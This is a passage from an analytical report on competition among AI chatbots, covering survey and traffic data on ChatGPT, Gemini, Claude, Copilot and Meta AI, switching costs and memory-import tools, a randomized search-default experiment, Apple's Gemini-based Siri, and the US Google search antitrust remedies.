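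People also misjudge how often they do things. Pew's 24% for daily use is three times what Ipsos found a few weeks later, when 8% of adults reported using AI on six or seven days of the past week. Pew had asked "about how often" people used a chatbot, while Ipsos asked them to count days. People who use a chatbot on most days may round up to daily. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that near-daily use on the Ipsos measure had reached 19% by August.

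Estimates of weekly use vary as well. Ipsos's figures imply that 50% of US adults used an AI service during a week in March. SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) reports 65% for May, and Simon's *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026) reports 49% from a survey in late summer. Use is unlikely to have risen by 15 points and then fallen by 16 while near-daily use was doubling, so most of the variation probably comes from differences in the surveys' questions and samples. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) adds that poor recall and the wish to give a respectable answer can lead people to over- or under-report their use.

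Careless survey answers distort the figures most for products with few users. If 1% of respondents ticked every box, they would barely affect ChatGPT's 31% but would make up a third of Claude's 3%. The October wave of Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) included an invented service to catch such respondents, and Ipsos removed anyone who claimed to use it.

### How many who know a product use it

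An earlier survey, for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), measured recognition of each product separately. The polling company YouGov questioned about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US) in June and July 2025. The share who had heard of ChatGPT ranged from 68% in Argentina to 79% in Denmark. An average of 22% had used it in the past week, or roughly three in ten of those who had heard of it.

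The public was barely aware of Claude and Perplexity, which many professionals like. For most of the smaller products, about 15% of people or fewer had heard the name.

The same calculation can be done more roughly for other products by dividing Ipsos's US weekly-use figures by the Reuters Institute's recognition figures.

| | Had heard of it, mid-2025 | Used it in the past week, US, March 2026 | Second figure as a share of the first |
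|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 68–79% (range of six countries) | 31% | 39–46% |
| Gemini | 59% (US) | 21% | 36% |
| Copilot | about 45% (US) | 11% | 24% |
| Claude | about 15% or less (six countries) | 3% | 20% or more |
| DeepSeek | 20% (six countries) | 1% | 5% |

Every figure in the last column is probably too high, since more people will have heard of these products by March 2026. Claude's figure is especially uncertain because Americans may have known the name better than people in the other five countries. Gemini's 36% falls to about 14% if only people who opened Gemini itself count as users. On that basis, people who know of Claude are at least as likely to use it weekly as people who know of Gemini are to use Gemini, and Claude's small public following has more to do with how few people know of it.

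### Changes during 2026

The Reuters Institute repeated its survey in August and September 2026. Simon reports that weekly use of AI in the original six countries had risen from 34% to 51%. ChatGPT's weekly use rose from 22% to 34%, according to fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a page of research notes on the survey. The notes seem to be machine-written and misdate the report to 2012, but their other main figures match Simon's.

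If the ChatGPT figure is right, 67% of weekly AI users used ChatGPT in 2026, up from 65% a year earlier, even though its share of web visits fell. This is possible because the average weekly user uses about two assistants, according to the same notes.

Weekly use of Claude grew from a very low base. Epoch AI found that 3.0% of US adults used it weekly in early March 2026, 4.4% ten days later and 4.3% in early April. Claude was the only service in the survey with a statistically significant rise, and it barely met the threshold (p = 0.0448 on a one-sided test). With around ten services tested, one could easily show a significant rise by chance. Visits to Claude's website also jumped that March, which makes a real increase more likely.

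Between February and July 2026, ChatGPT was the first choice of 33.7% of US adults who had used generative AI in the past 30 days, compared with 18.2% for Gemini, 8.2% for Copilot, 7.7% for Siri and 6.1% for Claude. These figures come from YouGov's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026), a press release for a brand-tracking service that YouGov sells to companies.

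ChatGPT's lead over Gemini, which YouGov describes as wide, shrank quickly from February to July, as ChatGPT lost 5.9 points and Gemini gained 6.8. If the 15.5-point lead is an average for those six months and the change was steady, the lead fell from about 22 points to about 9.

Claude compares better with ChatGPT on preference than on weekly use. It had 10% to 14% as many weekly users as ChatGPT in the spring polls, but 18% as many people preferred it. Knowledge workers were also more likely to prefer Claude (7.1%) than frontline and operational workers (1.9%). YouGov counts nurses and sales staff as knowledge workers, as well as programmers.

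### Is "ChatGPT" the generic word for a chatbot?

People sometimes say that "ChatGPT" now means any chatbot, as "hoover" means any vacuum cleaner in Britain. If so, ChatGPT may be the first product people think of when they want a chatbot. That would be valuable to OpenAI, because newcomers would look for it by name and rivals would have to pay to get their attention.

It could also mean that people call every chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI would gain much less from this. Someone who "asks ChatGPT" by typing into Gemini is still Google's user. A company can even lose its trademark this way, as Bayer did in the United States when "aspirin" became the ordinary word for the drug.

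These two claims need different evidence. A pollster could check the first by asking people to name a chatbot without giving them a list. Researchers could check the second by comparing what people say they used with a log of what they opened, or by asking them whether "ChatGPT" is a brand or a common noun.

Pew came closest to testing whether people can name a chatbot unprompted when it asked for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer at 29%, but this category included both people who named a brand and people who just said "chatbots", so at most 29% said "ChatGPT". Asking for a type of AI probably discouraged people from naming brands.

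The answers about use are some evidence against the second claim, that people call every chatbot ChatGPT. If they did, nearly all AI users should say they use ChatGPT. Pew's figures fit that pattern, with 44% of adults using ChatGPT and 49% using any chatbot, but the figures would look the same if nine in ten chatbot users really did use ChatGPT. In the Ipsos survey, only about six in ten weekly AI users selected ChatGPT. Some of the others had only seen a search summary, but they still didn't call it ChatGPT. Also, 59% of Americans had heard of a rival, Gemini, by mid-2025.

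ChatGPT is clearly the best-known and most widely used chatbot. These polls don't show that its name has become generic.

### Does recognition lead to use?

Pew's surveys from 2023 to 2025 tracked how many US adults had heard of ChatGPT and how many had ever used it.

| | Had heard of ChatGPT | Had used it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 73% | 18% |
| February–March 2024 | 66% | 23% |
| February–March 2025 | 80% | 34% |

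In July 2023, 54% of adults had heard of ChatGPT but never used it. By early 2025, use had risen by 16 points and recognition by only 7. At face value, these figures imply that at least 9 points of the growth in use came from people who already knew the name in 2023.

But recognition appears to have fallen by 7 points between 2023 and 2024. Millions of people are unlikely to have forgotten the name and relearned it within a year, so the measure is probably off by several points in at least one year. Starting from 2024 instead, recognition rose by 14 points and use by 11, so people who had only just heard of ChatGPT could in principle account for all the new users. The series shows that many people knew the name before they used the product, but not that knowing it made them use it, since news coverage and friends' recommendations could have increased both.

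DeepSeek shows that a chatbot can become known without being used much. Heavy news coverage in January 2025 helped make it known to 20% of people in the six countries surveyed by the Reuters Institute by that summer, yet only 1% of US adults used it weekly in March 2026. One reason may be that more people distrusted DeepSeek than trusted it.

People can also learn a chatbot's name by coming across the product. About 63% of Argentines had heard of Meta AI in mid-2025, probably because Meta had put it inside WhatsApp and Instagram.

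In the United States, not having heard of chatbots is no longer the main obstacle to using them in general. About half of adults don't use one, but only 13% have heard nothing about them, so roughly three-quarters of non-users have heard of them. When Pew asked non-users for their major reasons for not using chatbots, 60% said they weren't interested, 54% were concerned about their personal information and 45% didn't trust chatbots to be accurate. Only 29% said they didn't know how to use one.

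Claude has more to gain from becoming better known, because many people who already use AI have never heard of it. But people who found Claude while it was obscure were probably looking for something specific, such as help with code, so those who hear of it through an advert may be less likely to keep using it.

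## Habit and the cost of switching

In February 2026, 82.86% of visitors to ChatGPT's website were returning visitors, compared with 68.34% for Gemini and 66.31% for Perplexity, according to Similarweb data that the news site AIGazine reported. People return for different reasons, so a rival would need a different way to win over each kind of user.

Suppose four colleagues use ChatGPT every morning. Ana uses it out of habit, repeating her choice without comparing it with alternatives, which she hasn't thought about since she signed up. Ben thinks Claude would suit him better, but he faces a switching cost because he has a year of projects in ChatGPT and doesn't want to rebuild them. Chloe stays out of satisfaction, since she tried three assistants last month and liked ChatGPT best, while Dev has never heard of Claude.

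Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev look the same in traffic data, but they might switch for different reasons. An outage might be enough to make Ana look elsewhere, a tool that moves saved projects might win over Ben, and an advert might reach Dev, but Chloe will leave only for something better.

Economists often treat habit and switching costs together. Klemperer's 1995 survey of research, *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs*, gives "brand loyalty" as another name for switching costs. The difference between habit and switching costs matters here because making switching easier does little for someone who isn't considering it.

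Farrell and Klemperer's *Co-ordination and Lock-in* distinguishes switching costs, which tie a buyer to her own earlier choice, from network effects, which tie her to other people's choices. A messaging app is useless if none of your friends have it, but a chatbot answers just as well if you are its only user.

### When a change is worth making

In the models that Klemperer surveys, a user changes product only if the rival's extra value exceeds the switching cost. Let V be what a product is worth to her over the time she expects to use it, P what she pays over that time, and S the one-off cost of moving. She switches if

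(V of rival − P of rival) − (V of current product − P of current product) > S.

A teacher who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT might consider switching to Claude at the same price. If Claude's lesson plans needed less correction, they could save her 12 minutes a week, worth $4 if she values her time at $20 an hour. Switching would take three hours, worth $60, because she would have to rewrite her instructions, explain her classes again and get used to the new product.

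She would break even after 15 weeks. If she expects Claude's advantage to last a year, it is worth $208 and she should switch. If she expects OpenAI to catch up in ten weeks, it is worth only $40 and she should stay, even though she thinks Claude is better. Frontier developers release new models so often that the second expectation is reasonable. But if an import tool cuts the three hours to 30 minutes, switching costs $10 and she breaks even in under three weeks.

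The condition also shows how the four colleagues differ. The left side is zero or negative for Chloe, and positive but smaller than S for Ben. Dev can't put a value on a product he doesn't know about, and Ana never does the calculation.

The teacher could also multihome, which means using two competing products in the same period. She could keep ChatGPT and use the free version of Claude only for lesson plans. Setting that up might take an hour, and she would lose nothing she had stored. Once Claude had the details of her classes, leaving ChatGPT altogether would also be easier.

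### What builds up in an assistant

Many assistants keep a memory, a store of facts and preferences that carries over from one conversation to the next. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* includes a prompt for getting this information out of a rival's assistant, and its list gives a good idea of what can build up there:

- instructions about tone and format
- personal details such as job and family
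- projects and recurring topics
- the software the person uses
- corrections to the assistant's behaviour.

The user may have written some of this as custom instructions, which the assistant applies to every chat. The rest comes from ordinary conversation, so she may not know how much there is until she has to do without it.

Android Authority's *Gemini launches memory and chat import feature* argues that people tend to stay with one chatbot to keep its memory of them and their chat history, though it gives no data on how many do. Even within ChatGPT, both are tied to an account. People can now switch between two accounts on a phone, but each keeps its own chats, memory, settings and subscriptions, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026).

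Switching is difficult partly because users have learned which requests ChatGPT handles well and how to phrase them. They can't export that knowledge, though much of it probably applies to other assistants. Shared projects are harder to move because colleagues have to move too, which makes these projects one of the few sources of network effects for chatbots.

Personal agents could be harder to switch away from than chatbots. OpenAI's Dots, which it opened to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December 2026, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, Fortune reported that month. Switching to another company's agent would mean reconnecting those accounts and deciding again what the agent may do without asking. Trying a rival is also riskier, because a bad purchase does more harm than a bad answer. But OpenAI launched Dots only in September, so it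 is too early to know whether their users stay longer.

### Free trials and import tools

Trying a second chatbot usually costs nothing because the main assistants have free versions. They also work in much the same way, with a text box and a list of past chats. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* points out that a chatbot works well without knowing the user's preferences or past chats. A person who mostly asks unrelated questions may have almost nothing to transfer to a new one.

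Anthropic and Google both let people who switch assistants bring their memory from the old one. The user copies a prompt from Claude or Gemini, pastes it into the old assistant, and pastes the reply back. Claude then turns the reply into separate memory entries, which the user can check. The method needs no cooperation from the old assistant's developer, but it depends on the old assistant listing everything it has stored. Anthropic therefore ends its prompt by asking whether the list is complete.

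Google launched its version in March 2026. In the announcement, *Make the switch*, Sanglaji (2026) wrote that "starting over with an assistant that doesn't know you can feel daunting." Gemini can also import whole conversations. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, users download their history from ChatGPT or Claude and upload it as a ZIP file of up to 5 GB. The process may take up to a day.

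Both import tools have limits. Anthropic calls its tool experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work. Google's works only with personal accounts, and Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training models, which some people will see as a drawback of switching. At launch, Google excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It has since announced UK availability in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, but its help page still lists the UK as excluded.

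These tools make it easier to switch in either direction. Claude will also write out what it remembers about a user, who can then take it to another assistant. Neither Anthropic nor Google has published how many people have imported data, so the effect on switching is unknown.

### Do people use ChatGPT more over time?

The best data on habit would follow the same people for months. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) comes close, using a 0.1% sample of users who opened accounts between 15 October 2025 and 1 May 2026. Six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

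The second result is weaker than it sounds because the count of tasks is cumulative, so it can't fall and it rises whenever someone asks for something new. The sample also ends on 31 May, so only people who joined by about the end of November could have reached six months.

The result for messages depends on how OpenAI counted people who quit. Suppose 100 people send 10 messages each in their first month, and six months later half have left while the rest send 15 each. Messages per person have risen by 50% among those who stayed, but total messages have fallen by 25%. OpenAI says it excluded people who sent nothing in their first 28 days, but it doesn't explain how it treated those who stopped later.

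*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's internal data to track use of the product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. OpenAI reported in its summary of the study that groups of users who had signed up at the same time became more active as models improved and people discovered new uses. Better models and new uses both make ChatGPT more useful, so the increase in activity could reflect satisfaction as much as habit.

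The growth may also have stopped. According to a summary on Slashdot, long-term users' daily activity had levelled off since June 2025, and almost all recent growth came from new sign-ups. But the study's data end in July, so this plateau covers two months at most. Students, who are probably a large group among ChatGPT's users, also have less work in the summer.

Similarweb's *Top AI Tools by Web and App Usage (August 2025 Data)* (2025) measures how often people return to an app by dividing its daily users by its monthly users, a ratio known as stickiness. ChatGPT's was 43.87%, DeepSeek's and Perplexity's were both 20.10%, and Gemini's was 5.59%. Similarweb interprets ChatGPT's figure as the share of users who return daily, but the ratio would be the same if every user opened the app on 44% of days. On average, ChatGPT's users opened the app on 13.6 days that month and Gemini's on 1.7.

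Gemini's low figure may partly reflect people who opened it once because it came with their phone. According to Similarweb, ChatGPT still had the highest stickiness by mid-2026, and Claude's was slightly above Gemini's. MediaPost's *OpenAI Loyalty Settles In, Reshapes Advertising, Marketing Funnel* (2026), a commentary with data from the search-marketing company BrightEdge, reported in September that many consumers had begun to settle into routines with preferred chatbots. They might have done so out of habit, or because they had compared chatbots and were satisfied with their choice.

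### How many people use only one

In autumn 2025, Similarweb found that 82.2% of ChatGPT's users visited no other AI site, compared with 49.1% of Gemini's and 18% of Claude's. Much of the difference comes from ChatGPT's size, so these figures alone don't show that its users are the most loyal.

If 100 people use ChatGPT, 20 use Claude, and 15 of these people use both, ChatGPT's exclusivity is 85% (85 of 100 users) and Claude's is 25% (5 of 20). Claude's figure is lower because the same 15 people are a larger share of its users. When two products share users, the smaller one will always look less exclusive, even if those users like it more.

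The share of ChatGPT's visitors who use no other chatbot has probably fallen since. In a 2026 AIGazine article, Mordi put it at roughly 68% but didn't name a source or describe the method. Another AIGazine article gives some support for a decline, reporting that the share of ChatGPT's visitors who also used Gemini rose from about 9% at the start of 2025 to 23% in December. If the two series count visitors the same way, at most 77% of ChatGPT's visitors used no other chatbot by then.

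Website data also miss people who use ChatGPT on a laptop and Gemini on a phone. This may be one reason the Reuters Institute's survey results look so different, with the average weekly user using about two assistants. Survey answers can also include assistants built into other products.

PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* argues that most people start with one tool instead of trying several. In its survey of 840 people who had used a dedicated AI platform, 83% had used ChatGPT, 48% Gemini and 30% Copilot. But the ChatGPT and Gemini figures add up to 131%, so at least 31% of respondents must have used both. Respondents reported which products they had ever used, not which they used first, so the survey can't show that they stuck with their first.

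PYMNTS (2026) reports that power users try several platforms for different tasks, while mainstream and light users tend to settle on a familiar one. If this is right, people who use several platforms would account for a larger share of time spent and subscriptions than of users.

In a sponsored article for EMARKETER, Sensor Tower reported that traffic from ChatGPT's website to Claude grew by nearly 50% from April to May 2026. Claude received 2.1% of ChatGPT's outbound traffic over six months and 3.2% over the most recent 30 days, which made it the fifth most common destination.

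People who go from ChatGPT's site to Claude's may still be using both. Someone who pastes ChatGPT's answer into Claude for a second opinion, then returns, adds to the flow toward Claude every time. Sensor Tower didn't report the flow from Claude to ChatGPT, so the net movement is unknown. It did find that 6.4% of ChatGPT's app users also had Claude on their phones.

### The incumbency argument

The case for ChatGPT keeping its position runs roughly as follows:

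1. People who use a product often form a habit.
2. The habit outweighs ordinary differences in quality.
3. So the first product to attract a large public keeps its lead.

The first premise is plausible, and ChatGPT's stickiness fits it. But rivals' users can form habits too, and ChatGPT's early lead helps it less once they do. Monthly time per user rose by 40 minutes for Claude and 14 minutes for Gemini, according to Huang.

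There is much less evidence for the second premise. Testing it would require finding people who think a rival is better and checking whether they stay with their current assistant. The traffic data don't test this, because people who return to ChatGPT may simply think it is the best. There is some evidence that people can break their habits for reasons other than quality. The American Bazaar, reporting on Sensor Tower's research, describes a surge in people uninstalling ChatGPT after OpenAI's $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense, and says users are increasingly willing to switch assistants, often because of specific events.

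Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if most newcomers also choose ChatGPT, and people who have never used a chatbot have no habit to overcome. The growth figures in *How people are using GenAI chatbots* imply that at least 36% of the people using the three main chatbot sites in January 2026 hadn't used them in January 2025.

Economic theory gives a reason to doubt that switching costs keep new competitors out. Beggs and Klemperer, in *Multiperiod Competition with Switching Costs*, model a market with two firms in which new customers arrive and some old ones leave in every period. They find that switching costs raise prices and make the market more attractive to an entrant, even though many customers are already committed to the incumbent.

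This makes sense given the choice Klemperer describes between setting a low price to win new customers and a high one to profit from existing customers. An incumbent with many committed customers has more reason to choose the high price, which leaves new customers to the entrant. The comparison with chatbots is loose because most people pay nothing for them. OpenAI also still tries to attract new customers with a free version, although they have to put up with ads.

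ChatGPT has lost share of web visits, but its own visits hardly fell. The incumbency argument could still hold, because ChatGPT's users may have stayed while the market grew.

That reply supports part of the argument, since ChatGPT is still far ahead and there is no sign of a mass departure. But the conclusion was about keeping a lead, and the lead has shrunk. Steady traffic also doesn't prove that the same people stayed, because the total would be the same if ten million people left and ten million similar people joined.

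### New users, second products or defectors

ChatGPT's rivals can grow by attracting people new to chatbots, by becoming a second product for people who keep using ChatGPT, or by taking users away from it. The first source is large because more people are using chatbots, and the growing overlap between ChatGPT's and Gemini's users is good evidence for the second.

According to Similarweb, average monthly visits to generative AI sites rose by 70% in the year to May 2026, to 9.5 billion, while unique visitors rose by 57%, to 655 million. Most of the growth therefore came from an increase in visitors, and visits per visitor rose by only about 8%. Similarweb attributes that 8% rise to habit, but it could also come from people adding a second assistant.

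Web traffic at the end of 2025 gave an early indication that few people were leaving ChatGPT for good. In December, ChatGPT's traffic fell by 5.59% and Gemini's rose by 28.38%. In January, ChatGPT's traffic recovered while Gemini's passed 2 billion visits for the first time, Fortune reported. A holiday drop is a simpler explanation for ChatGPT's December decline than permanent switching, because ChatGPT would have needed a lot of new users to recover so quickly if most of the lost visits had come from people moving to Gemini for good.

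Using a second assistant also makes sense if people want different things from each. Similarweb's *AI Platform Personas* reports that the median prompt on Claude is 17 words long, with 5.6 prompts per session, compared with 12 words and 2.2 prompts on Gemini. These figures describe separate audiences, so they don't show one person dividing work between the two. But Tom Grant, vice-president of research at Apptopia, argued in comments the company published in February (Apptopia, 2026) that people were no longer just experimenting and had begun to build their work around specific products for specific uses.

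Apptopia later ran the most direct test, comparing people's use of AI assistants in the 30 days before and after they downloaded a second assistant's app. It found that in every combination but one, people kept using the new app and spent more time in the old one. The exception was ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude, who then spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT.

ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude still spent an average of 24.9 minutes a day in ChatGPT, compared with 26.1 in Claude. If the ChatGPT figure is for the month after the download, they had cut their time there by about four minutes a day, and most of their time in Claude was additional use.

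The test has two weaknesses. People may download a second assistant when they have more work for AI to do, such as at the start of a project, and that alone could raise their use of the first. Apptopia also measured time per daily active user, which covers only the days when someone opens the app, so the test could miss people who switched away from ChatGPT. A person who went from using it every day to once a week could show no decline, and one who deleted it would drop out of the average.

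Claude is still the most likely of the rivals to have taken usage from ChatGPT. In autumn 2025, Similarweb found that four in five Claude users also visited another AI site, so Claude was mostly a second product. Its web visits have grown about sixfold since then, and its newer users may be different. Some will have started with Claude, as beginners did with ChatGPT in 2023, and would have to be persuaded to try ChatGPT.

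## Defaults and distribution through existing products

A company that already makes people's phones, browsers or office software can put its assistant in front of them before they go looking for one. The strongest way is to make the assistant the default, the option people get without choosing. On many Android phones, for example, holding down the power button opens Gemini unless the owner changes the setting.

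A default guarantees that an assistant is present, but not that anyone opens or prefers it. Suppose a new Windows laptop has Copilot on its taskbar. The owner clicks the icon once, perhaps by accident, then takes all her questions to ChatGPT. She could truthfully tell a pollster that she has used Copilot, and it would be true that Copilot "reaches" her, but neither fact would show which assistant she wants.

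Companies have several routes to people who already use their products, and some require more effort from the user than others.

| Route | Example | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Gemini on Android, Copilot on Windows | Press a button or tap an icon |
| Browser | Gemini in Chrome, Copilot in Edge | Open a side panel |
| Search | AI summaries above Google's results | Nothing beyond searching |
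| Office software | Gemini in Gmail, Copilot in Word | Notice the button and have a plan that includes it |
| Messaging app | Meta AI in WhatsApp | Start a chat with it |
| Phone plan | A free subscription with a mobile contract | Claim the offer and sign in |

Search requires the least effort from users. Google's AI summaries appear on nearly four in ten US searches, according to Similarweb estimates reported by The Next Web. A phone plan only lowers the price of an AI product. The customer still has to get the product, so the plan doesn't make it a default.

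### Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI

Gemini's share of web visits rose from 5.6% in February 2025 to a peak of 28.6% in June 2026. ChatGPT had 8.1 times as many visits as Gemini in August 2025 but only 1.9 times as many by May 2026, according to Momentic.

The phone news site PhoneArena treated Gemini's rise as growth in intentional use, since the visit figures leave out AI summaries in Google Search. But Momentic points out that some visits to Gemini's site come from other Google products, so Gemini's share can change when Google changes those entry points. Web visits also leave out much of the use of Gemini in its Android app, the Google app and the Workspace office suite. The visit figures may therefore overstate how many people seek Gemini out and understate how much they use it.

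Distribution can't explain the whole rise, because Google already had Android, Search and Workspace when Gemini's share was 5.6%. Gemini's share began to climb steadily in September 2025. Google had added a popular image editor to Gemini in late August, and in September it began putting Gemini into Chrome for US desktop users. The product improvement and the new placement came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

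Copilot is built into Windows and Office, and 17% of US adults told Pew in February 2026 that they used it, but it drew only 0.7% of web visits that October. The next table shows each assistant's US web visits per adult who reports using it, assuming a US adult population of about 267 million.

| | Say they use it, February 2026 | US web visits, October 2026 | Visits per person who says they use it |
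|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 1.22 billion | 10 |
| Gemini | 24% | 320 million | 5 |
| Copilot | 17% | 22 million | 0.5 |
| Claude | 6% | 287 million | 18 |

Claude's figure is too high because Claude gained many users between the two dates. Copilot's US visits were about the same in February as in October, so its figure doesn't have that problem. On average, people who say they use Copilot visit its website once every two months, so they must either use it mostly somewhere else or hardly use it.

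Momentic notes that most Copilot use happens inside Windows, Edge and Microsoft 365, so web visits understate its reach more than any other assistant's. But people who do visit Copilot's site stay for an average of two and a half minutes, compared with six and a half for ChatGPT. The Next Web reports that US monthly users of the Microsoft 365 Copilot app fell by 31% in a year.

Meta AI is harder still to assess, because web data can't show what people do inside WhatsApp, Instagram or Facebook. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in May 2025 that it had 1 billion monthly users, but the Ipsos survey suggested that only about 2% of US adults had opened Meta AI itself in a given week. The Next Web reports that US monthly users of the Meta AI app grew by 435% in a year, more than for any other assistant it lists, but the app launched only in April 2025, so the growth started from a very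 small base. Only Meta knows how many WhatsApp users open the assistant on purpose and how many tap it by accident while searching for a contact.

### An experiment with search engines

The best evidence on the effect of defaults comes from web search. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited US desktop users in spring 2024, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final analysis covers the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. At the start, 96% used Google for most of their searches.

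The team assigned the Google users at random to a control group or to one of three treatments:

- One group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default, and got instructions for setting it. Only 1.2% switched to Bing.
- Another group got an offer of money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks, and then had to make the same active choice. At $10, 58% switched, and 33% of those kept Bing afterwards.
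- A third group got $10 to make Bing their default for two days, with no reminder to change it back. Of these users, 81% accepted. Bing still had 60% of the searches made by those who complied after two weeks, and 46% after two months.

The first result suggests that most Google users believe they prefer Google, but the paid trial shows that many had underestimated Bing. In an exit survey of people who chose to keep Bing, 66% said it was better than they expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

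Inattention also mattered. Among people who still had Bing after the two-day change, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep it.

The team then fitted a model to these results. In it, 34% of users never reconsider their default, and the rest eventually pick whichever search engine they think is better. The estimated cost of switching is less than one cent, so it can be ignored here. If p is the proportion of people who would choose a product when paying attention, its share is roughly

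- 0.66 × p if it is not the default
- 0.34 + 0.66 × p if it is.

Among attentive Chrome users, about 3% would choose Bing if they hadn't tried it and 18% if they knew how good it is. If users were informed, Bing would get 12% of them as the alternative (66% attentive × 18%) and 46% as the default. The 34-point difference is the share of inattentive users, who keep whichever search engine is the default.

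In the US desktop search market, removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs would raise Bing's share from 11% to 24%. Google would still have 76%, down from 89%, so preference accounts for most of its lead. Asking new Chrome users to choose a search engine would add only 1.3 points to Bing's share. Making Bing the default on every browser would add 39 points, but it would leave the average user worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people would end up with a search engine they like less.

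The sample was younger and better educated than US adults, and people who take surveys for money may respond more strongly to a $10 offer. The experiment also excluded phones, where changing a default could be harder. Microsoft supplied data, three members of the research team had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had done litigation consulting for Google.

### From search engines to assistants

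The finding about trying Bing probably applies best to chatbots. A chatbot's quality is hard to judge without using it, and a default can get people to try one they would never have looked for. If they had underestimated it, some will keep using it.

The 34-point advantage is much less likely to carry over to assistants. A browser sends every search typed into its address bar to one search engine, and only 6.6% of participants made more than a tenth of their searches on another. But people use assistants side by side. A phone can open Gemini from the power button and still have ChatGPT on its home screen, so an inattentive owner may keep using the app she already knows.

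Google was both the incumbent and the default in the experiment, whereas most users of ChatGPT, the leading assistant, had to download it or look it up. Inattention can therefore help ChatGPT as well as Gemini. Switching assistants may also be harder than switching search engines, because assistants can store projects and memories.

In another treatment, the extension reversed the order of the results on each page for some participants who had agreed to use Bing. They rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 points, which was within the margin of error. If chatbot users are as tolerant, an assistant that comes with a phone can keep them without being the best. But they may notice a bad answer to a long question more readily than a badly ordered page of links.

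The experiment also suggests one reason why Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI fared differently. Changing the default search engine redirected something participants already did about 11 times a day. People also come to Google's search box when they have a question, whereas someone writing in Word can ignore the Copilot button, and someone in WhatsApp usually wants to reach a person.

This explanation fits the three cases, but nobody seems to have tested it on assistants. A weak model is a less convincing explanation for Copilot's results, since Copilot uses OpenAI's models as well as Microsoft's own. Those results could still come from how Microsoft built the product, or from people having already chosen ChatGPT.

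### Gemini's models inside Siri

Apple's agreement with Google puts Gemini's technology on the iPhone without making the Gemini app a default there. The companies announced the multi-year collaboration in a joint statement that Google (2026) published on 12 January. Apple would base its own models, which help power Siri, on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Apple's AI features would continue to run on its devices and private cloud. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*.

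*Apple s’associe à Alphabet pour intégrer Gemini aux iPhone* (Joux, 2026) describes the arrangement as white-label, meaning that Apple offers Google's technology under the Apple name. In June, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, told reporters that Siri uses neither the Gemini app nor any of the models that Google provides to its customers (*Craig Federighi Details Apple's Collaboration with Google for Siri AI*).

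Someone who asks Siri a question may rely on Google's AI without opening Gemini, creating an account or learning its name. Google gains Apple as a large customer but has no direct relationship with the iPhone's owner. It may still gain influence over Apple. Olson (2026) argues in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google* that Apple risks depending too much on a competitor.

OpenAI has a more visible but weaker position on the iPhone. In iOS 27, Apple's 2026 operating system, the Siri app starts with Siri but lets users switch quickly to ChatGPT (Mendes, 2026, *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*). Anthropic may get a similar place. MacRumors reported in September that Apple's code allows Claude to appear as a Siri extension, though Apple may not offer the feature (*Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows*, 2026).

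In late November, Siri was still based on Gemini models, and Apple had begun paying news publishers to improve Siri's answers, according to The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool to Improve its Siri AI*.

### The US search case

Apple's older agreement with Google, which makes Google the default search engine in Apple's browser, was central to a US antitrust case that now also limits how Google can distribute Gemini. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. In September 2025 he barred Google for six years from making exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, browser, older voice assistant or Gemini app, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*.

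Google can still pay a phone maker to install Gemini. But the opinion, which Picker (2025), in *Antitrust Fall 2025*, reproduces, sets three limits on such deals:

- Google can't make its payments for one app, such as Search, depend on the partner also installing Gemini.
- It can't make payments depend on keeping Gemini on a device for more than a year.
- It can't stop the partner from distributing a rival's AI product at the same time.

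Samsung, for example, could accept money to install Gemini and still install ChatGPT beside it.

Mehta refused to ban payments for defaults altogether. The U.S. Department of Justice, which wants the ban, describes his reasons in its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). He accepted that phone makers would tend to stay with Google because it could pay more, but he worried that a ban would harm companies that depend on the money. Google had paid Apple $20 billion in 2022. He also thought AI companies were in a better financial position to compete than existing search engines, and was prepared to reconsider a ban if competition didn't recover.

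The order could also help Google's AI rivals. Those that plan to compete in search can apply for some of Google's search data, and for its search results for up to five years. In the first year, they could use Google's results for at most 40% of their queries. A developer whose assistant answers questions from the web could use these results while building its own search index.

The outcome is still uncertain. Google wants the appeals court to overturn the ruling, and MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's argument that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws." The Justice Department wants the payment ban but is not appealing Mehta's refusal to make Google sell Chrome. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December.

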